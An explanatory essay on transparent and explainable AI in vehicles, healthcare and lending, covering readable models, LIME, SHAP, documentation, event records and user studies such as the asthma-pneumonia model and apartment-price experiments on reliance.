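# Transparent AI in vehicles, healthcare and finance: expected benefits for accountability, error detection and user confidence

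## Three expected benefits and how to test them

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means making information about a system's workings, data, performance or past actions available to people outside it. It matters because many AI systems are "black boxes". A neural network, for instance, may pass its input through millions of numerical weights to produce an output, and even its builders cannot follow that calculation as they could a written rule. When such a system helps steer a car, read a scan or decide on a loan, the people involved may want to know more than the result.

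*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft technical standard, cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Transparency appears in 73 of them, more often than any other principle. Supporters of transparency expect that someone will have to answer for an AI system's bad decisions, that people will catch more of its mistakes, and that users will have well-founded confidence in the system.

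Accountability is easiest to picture in a road accident. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, no driver can say what happened, so investigators need to know what the sensors detected in the seconds before the crash and, ideally, how the software chose its course. Winfield and colleagues, whose standard covers vehicles, diagnostic software and loan systems, hold that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency.

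For error detection, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a hypothetical model that predicts flu. A short list beside the prediction shows that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it. A doctor can check the list against medical knowledge and reject a prediction that rests on bad reasons.

In lending, the hoped-for benefit is user confidence. A loan officer who sees that two missed payments drove the score, rather than just the word "refuse", should feel surer of a sound recommendation and warier of a poor one. Explanations also matter to applicants, and some laws oblige lenders to give reasons. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses a rejected loan application to illustrate why regulation is relevant.

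Regulators, developers and researchers have all made claims of this sort. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) report in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that the US Food and Drug Administration asked for an "appropriate level of transparency" towards users in a discussion paper on AI-based medical software. They conclude that omitting explanations from clinical decision software threatens core ethical values of medicine. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) quotes similar statements from the US standards agency NIST and from Google's guidance on good AI practice, where the company calls interpretability crucial to trust.

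Shen quotes them to disagree. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who receive a pacemaker check their pulse by hand and gradually learn to trust the device. Shen argues that people need evidence of how a model behaves, which they can get by running it on inputs of their choice without looking inside. This is a good argument against transparency in the sense of showing how a model works inside, but not in the sense of publishing test results, which are the kind of evidence Shen wants people to have.

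### Four things called transparency

A **readable model** is simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. A bank might score applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for missed payments, and anyone with the points table can redo the sum. The model must also be small, because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, nobody can take in a weighted sum with hundreds or thousands of terms, even if every weight is visible. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it. Amann and colleagues think readable models are often less accurate, but they note that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees and attributes the apparent loss to poor modelling.

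A **post-hoc explanation** is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For images, it is often a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. One way to make a heat map is to cover the image patch by patch and record how much the output changes each time. A radiologist might see a red area over the lower left lung, but would still have to work out what about that area mattered.

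Two methods dominate for text and tables. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains a single case at a time. To explain how a model classified a message, the program makes many copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a small weighted sum to the results, in which the copies closest to the original message count most heavily. The fit penalises both departures from the model's behaviour near this message and the use of too many words. The words that remain in the sum, with their weights, are the explanation. It holds only for inputs close to that message, and if the model's behaviour is very irregular even there, no faithful explanation of this simple form may exist.

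"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a program that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation for one post showed that the program relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The accuracy figure did not reveal this flaw. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

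SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. The players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one applicant's at 30%. The model estimates her risk at 15% when given only her income and at 22% when given only her missed payments. If income is added first, it contributes 5 points and the missed payments contribute 15. If the missed payments are added first, they contribute 12 points and income contributes 8. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives 6.5 points to income and 13.5 to missed payments. The shares always add up to the full gap, here 20 points. *Generating Counterfactual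 and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that LIME does not guarantee this.

Both methods list what influenced a prediction, but neither can confirm that the prediction is correct, because a wrong prediction can come with a sensible-looking list.

**Documentation** covers the whole system, including its technical specification, the composition and origin of its training data, and its test results. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act uses "transparency" in this wide sense, to include technical documentation and any information that lets an organisation interpret the system's output and use it properly.

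An **event record** is data logged while the system runs, so that someone can reconstruct its behaviour later. It is modelled on the flight data recorder, which Winfield and colleagues consider essential for autonomous systems. A car's record might hold sensor readings, speed, steering and warnings to the driver, each with a time stamp.

These four things serve different people. Developers benefit most from post-hoc explanations, because they can both read them and change the model. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well there, but performed far worse at other sites. It had been responding to traces of the X-ray machine that the hospital used for intensive-care patients. Amann and colleagues argue that explanation methods let developers find such faults before clinical trials begin. That is plausible,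 though in this case the fault was discovered because the model failed at other sites.

Professional users such as doctors and fraud analysts judge individual cases with little time, so they need a readable model or a brief explanation that helps them decide whether to overrule the output. Certifiers and regulators want documentation. Accident investigators and courts need the event record most, and then the documentation to interpret it. The requirements can differ even within one office. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that scores about 4.2 million transactions a day and blocks suspect ones automatically. The analysts who review blocked payments want to see which features raised the score, while compliance officers want tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct any single decision months later.

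Patients and refused applicants, the people affected by the decisions, are the hardest to serve. According to Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, they tend not to ask for technical detail. They want to know that a model is in use, what data it draws on and whether an outside party has audited it. Nahar and colleagues asked 194 participants in a graduate software course to explain a hypothetical device that screens for diabetic eye disease to readers including nurses and patients. Most participants could use the explanation software, but they wrote pages that only another developer would understand. Stricter enforcement of a written transparency policy made participants comply more often but did little to improve the quality of their explanations. These results may not apply to medical-device companies because the participants were students working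 on a course assignment, although most companies also lack specialists in explanation.

### Accountability and calibrated trust

"Accountability" is an even looser word than "transparency". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that it had become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition that an observer can check. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines to public embarrassment, and someone other than the forum may impose them. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information.

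Bovens was writing about European government, but the definition carries over to the crash with the cyclist. The manufacturer is the actor and the court is the forum. The event record lets the court check the manufacturer's account, and damages are the consequence. If the manufacturer published every log on its website but no court or regulator ever examined them, it would be highly transparent but accountable to nobody. Bovens argues that openness is an important precondition of accountability but does not amount to it, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. One can therefore accept the claim by Winfield and colleagues that accountability is impossible without transparency and still find cases where extensive disclosure did not lead to accountability.

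User confidence needs a similar distinction. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

Users' trust in an AI system should be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's reliability. A doctor with calibrated trust in a scan-reading program relies on it for the kinds of image it reads well and double-checks the kinds it reads badly. Poorly calibrated trust leads users to accept wrong advice (overreliance) or reject correct advice (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured such behaviour and concluded that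 trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Users who judge a system's advice well and users who accept it blindly can both report high trust.

### An example with 100 cases

Explanations can improve results even when they make users worse at detecting errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives yes-or-no answers in 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, users accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

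| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong answers rejected (errors caught) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so a user who rejects a wong answer ends up with the right one. The number of correct decisions is therefore the number of right answers accepted plus the number of errors caught. With explanations, this total rises from 74 to 78, and a company could truthfully advertise that explanations improve accuracy, even though users now catch 6 of the system's 20 errors, down from 10.

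Users now accept 86 answers out of 100 instead of 74, and since most of the answers are right, accepting more of them produces more correct decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a formula that separates this effect from users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If people accept a share *A* of the answers from a system with accuracy *p*, and have no such ability, their expected accuracy is *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*). For this system, accepting 74% of answers blindly would produce 64.4 correct decisions out of 100, and accepting 86% blindly would produce 71.6. The extra acceptance alone should have added 7.2 correct decisions. The actual gain is 4, because users have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

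The explanations stopped users from rejecting 8 right answers but led them to accept 4 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it easily could in a cancer clinic, these users were better off without the explanations. If only the number of correct decisions matters, it would be best to leave the users out, since the system scores 80 by itself.

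### What a fair test needs

To find out what an explanation adds, an experiment needs an AI-only comparison, which is a group or stage in which people see the system's answer without the explanation. It also needs cases in which the experimenters know the AI is wrong, and it must record what people do as well as what they say about the system. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that show why each requirement matters.

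In one study, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% after the explanation. Comparing only the first and last scores would have credited the explanations with a gain of almost 12 points, all of which came from the AI's answer alone. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely moved when the answer appeared but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve.

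The other two studies gave each participant ten problems and, in the groups with AI help, fixed the AI's answers at six right and four wrong. Because each problem had several possible answers, Cohen and colleagues counted an error as recovered only if the participant chose the correct answer, not merely rejected the AI's. On logic questions from the American law-school admission test, explanations written by a language model raised recovery from 27.5% to 47.5%, and accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations can evidently help people correct AI errors, perhaps most easily when the reader can check a verbal argument step by step. Even so, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. On the visual puzzles, recovery was lower with language-model explanations (16.2%) than with any other form of AI support, although with 20 people per group the differences were not statistically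 significant.

In the law-school study, opinions and results agreed. Participants gave the language model's explanations the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, although the differences in trust were not statistically significant. Among the 27 puzzle-solvers, however, confidence rose after the explanation but accuracy did not. An experimenter who collects only opinions cannot tell whether they match the results.

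Researchers disagree about whether people should give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues think they should, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a user followed good advice or would have reached the same answer anyway. Schoeffer and colleagues reply that in many real jobs the AI's output is on the screen from the start, and that people may cling to a first guess. Asking first better isolates the effect of advice, but showing everything at once is closer to how a clinic or a bank would use the system.

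The choice of participants matters at least as much. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. A novice may have no independent knowledge to check the AI's reasons against, whereas the doctor in the flu example was supposed to have that knowledge.

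## A pneumonia model whose error doctors could read

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. One of the methods produced a list of if-then rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia, although doctors know they are more likely to.

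*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes this incident. The incident is the strongest argument for readable models because people read the model, found a dangerous error and kept that error from reaching patients.

### How asthma came to look protective

The rule described the data correctly. People with asthma tend to seek care early, as Caruana (2017) notes in his lecture slides. Doctors also consider an asthmatic with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so the hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The models had asthma as an input but not the treatment that followed, so the benefit of intensive care appeared as an effect of asthma, which is a form of confounding.

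Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they stay at home and 5% die if they receive intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. All the asthmatics in the records received intensive care, so their recorded death rate is 5%, and a model trained on the records predicts 5% for them. A hospital that uses this prediction to decide whom to admit will send asthmatics home, where 20% of them will die.

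Developers normally check a model on held-out data, which are cases set aside during training. That check could not reveal this error because the held-out patients came from the same records, and the asthmatics among them had received intensive care too. In the invented example, 5% of them die, exactly as predicted, so a model that rated asthmatics as high-risk would score worse. Exposing the error would require test data on asthmatics whom doctors had sent home, and Caruana points out that collecting such data would be unethical.

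The prediction is correct for some purposes. Caruana (2022) describes the unedited model as good for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the usual care. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

The researchers had also trained neural networks, the most accurate models in the project, and assumed that these had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining without the asthma input, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else was wrong with them. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned to send them home.

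The team instead chose logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight. Logistic regression was less accurate than the neural network. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another the gap was about 0.02.

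### One curve per input

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, with a readable model that they hoped would not sacrifice accuracy. A generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, b sets the baseline, and the x's are the inputs, such as age, temperature and asthma. Each f converts one input into risk points. In logistic regression, every f is a straight line. In a GAM, it can curve to fit the data, but because it depends on only one input, a person can see all of it on a graph. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for ten pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which they displayed as coloured grids.

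To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the corresponding number of points on the vertical axis. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The age curve contributes −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If all the other inputs contribute nothing, the total is −2.47 for a 40-year-old and −1.85 for an 86-year-old, or risks of about 8% and 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which multiplies the odds of dying by at least 2.7.

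The graphs exposed several oddities. The heart-rate curve did not distinguish among rates from 40 to 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found no patients in that range. Apparently whoever compiled the data had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

The GAM had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain do too, probably for the same reason. The 1990s team had missed the last two patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, suggests that the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which went unnoticed because the rule-learning method had produced no rules about them. Reading the rules had therefore revealed only some of the problems in the data.

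Editing a GAM is simple. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so an editor can delete one without pushing the predictions up or down overall. An editor can also redraw the asthma curve so that asthma adds risk.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a program for making such edits with a mouse. In a video call, a physician and three researchers used it on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, which left asthmatics with an average predicted risk. They considered this a cautious first step, since the true risk may well be higher. They also found that the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger, and raised it to match slightly younger patients. This second edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on the sample they used for checking, so accuracy alone would not have justified it.

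Caruana and colleagues compared the GAM with random forests and LogitBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees and are much harder to read. They also tested all the methods on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The table gives the AUC on held-out patients.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
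| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs of inputs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models did at least as well as the others on pneumonia and nearly matched the best on readmission. The comparison includes no neural network, but the 1990s network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the best GAM.

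The pneumonia GAM was easier to read than the readmission model. It had 56 terms, few enough for a doctor with patience to look at them all. The readmission model had more than 4,000, so for each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. That helps to explain a single prediction, but doctors could easily miss a bad curve among the thousands of other terms.

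### Rudin's argument, and the trouble with images

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions wherever they can, rather than build a black box and explain it afterwards.

Her first reason is that black boxes often offer no advantage. She finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data are a table of meaningful inputs, such as age or number of missed payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition asking entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

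Rudin also suggests why this might happen often. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and if that collection is large, it probably includes a readable one. This is a conjecture, and even if a readable model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation and expertise.

Her second reason is that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, the user does not know which cases make up the other 10%. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions may use different inputs. For example, an explanation might cite race when the model predicts reoffending only from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in American data.

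Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task.

Her first argument is convincing for tabular data, and the pneumonia results support it. Her second argument is weaker than she suggests, because an imperfect explanation can still be useful. LIME's explanations are approximations, but they were good enough to reveal that the program sorting posts about religion relied on words in the message headers.

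The main objection to Rudin is that some tasks have no readable model as accurate as a black box, and image reading is the usual example. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains there and that readability is harder to define for images, since a short formula over individual pixels would be meaningless. She proposes neural networks that compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. Such a network might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble stored examples of that species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes their developers derived them from.

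This is promising, but it falls short of what the pneumonia doctors had. The network learns what counts as similar, so a radiologist could see that it had matched two patches of lung but not how they were alike. The pneumonia GAM also didn't have to process images. Its inputs included chest X-ray findings, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, but only as entries in a table after someone had read the X-ray.

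More recent work tries to repair image models in a similar way to the pneumonia model. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students reviewed the visual concepts that image models used and marked those that should not matter, so that developers could remove them and retrain the models. The study had only six sessions, and none of the participants was a specialist in a field like radiology.

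### Developers looking for planted faults

Researchers and physicians caught the asthma error when they examined the model before any hospital used it. They had time to look, and they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. Lay users who see a readable model while making one decision after another lack both the time and the subject knowledge. Professional developers have the time but may lack the knowledge.

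Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), including Caruana, tested such developers in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They trained models on 1994 American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and built in six problems that data scientists commonly face. For instance, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, which produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data with either a GAM or SHAP charts of a less readable model, and answered questions that pointed them towards each problem.

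On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The graph showed the error clearly, but this reader had no firm belief about 38-year-olds for it to contradict.

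The study shows that people can easily miss a visible fault, but every participant used a tool, so it cannot show whether the charts helped at all.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the real charts, and others saw versions with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use, though those with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy it. GAM users answered questions about their charts more accurately than SHAP users did, which supports the case for readable models. But hardly anyone understood the charts fully. Only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis meant on the graphs of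 single inputs, and almost half did not understand it at all.

In the asthma case, everyone agreed on the direction of the error, but experts can disagree about whether a pattern is a fault. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists, four of them from finance, a GAM that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Applicants with almost no debt scored worse than those with a little more. Two participants raised the score for applicants with almost no debt, one of them because people should not be penalized for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, reasoning that people who have never borrowed may well be riskier. A fourth would not change it without asking finance experts.

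Clinical knowledge may also be harder to apply to single cases than to a whole model. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), clinicians evaluated 36 prostate cancer patients and chose between a model constrained to be consistent with clinical knowledge and an unconstrained one. They picked the constrained model 47.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A whole curve that slopes the wrong way gives a physician a much clearer signal than two predictions for the same patient.

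Time is another obstacle. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a trial with kidney specialists and obstetricians. Some praised a module that put a patient's individual values in context and marked safe and risky ranges, much as a GAM curve does. But one obstetrician thought the module would be more useful for "model validation by engineers" or retrospective research than for bedside decisions.

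### Can post-hoc explanations reveal an unsuspected flaw?

Many developers have no readable model and rely on post-hoc explanations to find faults. Rudin criticized these explanations but thought they could work. Her example is a fault like the one in the Mount Sinai model, which responded to traces of the X-ray machine. She writes that even an explainable model would have revealed it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of claim in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a false clue to training images, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one task, the models estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays, and the tag appeared only on images from one age group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to other images switched its prediction to that group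 more than 85% of the time.

Heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and chose images that contained it, but the maps mostly missed the blur. A developer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it, and for those images the explanations gave no clear sign of a problem. A method called TCAV measures how strongly a model depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", but the user has to name the concept and supply example images, so the method cannot find a flaw that nobody has thought of.

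Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible false clues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
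|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues are a little harsh in concluding that no method was effective without a warning. Among participants without a warning, heat maps and concept scores each lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, while the sound model's rating stayed at 4. People became hesitant, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a deployment. Only the group that had both a warning and concept scores rated the faulty model unfavorably.

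*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown false correlations. But its score rates the explanation methods, so it doesn't show whether a person looking at the explanations would notice those correlations.

Heat maps also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not rely on it. A larger experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, suggests why. They trained models to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none.

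The first group of models did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on held-out pictures with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals. As with asthma, the problem did not show up in test data from the same source.

Clark and colleagues then applied five common heat-map methods to all the models. Every method highlighted the watermark strongly in all three conditions, even for models trained without watermarked pictures. The presence of a watermark in a picture explained at least 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-finding filter, which uses no information about the model. A developer who sees the watermark highlighted therefore cannot tell whether the model depends on it. Running the model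 on the same pictures with and without the watermark would be a more direct test, but someone has to suspect the watermark first.

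## Price-estimation experiments: readable models and missed mistakes

The doctors and researchers who caught the asthma error were checking a model for faults, whereas people who use a finished model have to decide in each case whether to believe its output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether a readable model helps people make that decision. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses before each one so that they could not adjust them to fit the data. In three of the four, participants who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

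### Same prices, different screens

The participants, recruits from the crdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. The screen always listed eight facts about the apartment, including its floor area, its maintenance fee and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Most participants also saw a price from a model. One version of the model used only two of the eight facts:

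price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model's estimate for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet was $1,015,000, which the screen rounded to $1.0 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

The other version used all eight facts but kept the same weights for bathrooms and floor area. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price, so any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation. The groups without the formula provide the AI-only comparison that many studies of explanations lack. A fifth group worked without a model.

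In the first experiment, 1,250 people each received a flat $2.50. They practised on ten apartments, learning the sale price of each afterwards. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves, without learning the sale price. The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the sale price |
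|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Compared with people who saw no formula, people who saw the short one were much better at guessing the model's price estimate, but those who saw the long one were worse.

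Understanding the model did not lead people to use it better. The two-input model's error on these apartments averaged about $178,000, so every group would have done better to copy it. Yet in the comparison the researchers had preregistered, people who saw the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. With the groups pooled, the estimates of people who saw a formula were about $12,000 further from the model's than those of people who did not. That difference was statistically significant in this experiment but not in the second.

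On a five-point scale, people with the short formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model's predictions than people with the eight-input black box, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The formula's obvious weakness is that it adds $350,000 for every extra bathroom, however small the apartment is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this by reading the formula and used it to choose the last two apartments, for which the model's price was far too high.

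One apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input formula gives $1.19 million. The researchers made up the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives about $1.5 million for it.

Everyone could see the number of bedrooms, which the short formula does not use. This is a case of the "broken leg problem", named after the example of a model that predicts how often people go to the cinema. Even if the model is very good, anyone who knows that someone has just broken a leg should overrule its prediction for that person.

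The researchers had expected the formula to help people notice the mistake, but it made them less likely to notice it. For the invented apartment, the four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price. For the real apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, but people who saw a formula were further from the actual sale price. People without any model gave the most accurate estimates for that apartment.

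New York prices might have confused participants from elsewhere, so the second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all prices by ten to match typical American ones. The short formula again helped people guess the model's price but did not make them follow it more closely, and people who saw a formula were again worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

### Did the formula overload people?

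The third experiment, with 1,000 new people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then went through the apartments again, with their first estimate and the model's price on the screen, and gave a final estimate. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

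Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a model price of $1.2 million and settles on $1,050,000 has a weight of 0.5. Someone who adopts the model's price has a weight of 1. Unlike the distance measure, the weight distinguishes people who moved towards the model's price from people who already agreed with it.

The average weight was 0.64 in both groups that saw a formula, and 0.55 and 0.60 in the two groups that did not. The registered comparison, between the short formula and the eight-input black box, was not significant. Attributing the eight-input black box's prices on screen to a "Human Expert" instead of a "Model" made no difference either. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the two inflated prices about as well as everyone else.

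Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons why the harm disappeared. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's price. People with the short formula guessed that price accurately, so for the odd apartments they saw a number that was far too high. In the third experiment, they saw their own earlier estimate instead.

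The second reason is information overload. A formula adds numbers to the screen, and people busy with them may overlook that the apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In the third experiment, everyone had already studied the apartments without this distraction.

The fourth experiment tested 800 people, using only the two-input model. Participants no longer guessed the model's price, which removed that anchor. For the odd apartments, half of the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and were asked to take this into account. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table shows the average estimates.

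| Group | 726 square feet (model's price $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model's price $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Formula hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Formula visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Formula hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the formula once again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so the harm does not depend on the guessing step. With the warning, the difference between people who saw the formula and those who did not was no longer significant. An invented apartment has no known right price, and $1.5 million for the larger one is not absurd. An ordinary apartment of 788 square feet in the same experiment had sold for $1.17 million. The smaller invented apartment is a clearer test, and its results show the same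 pattern.

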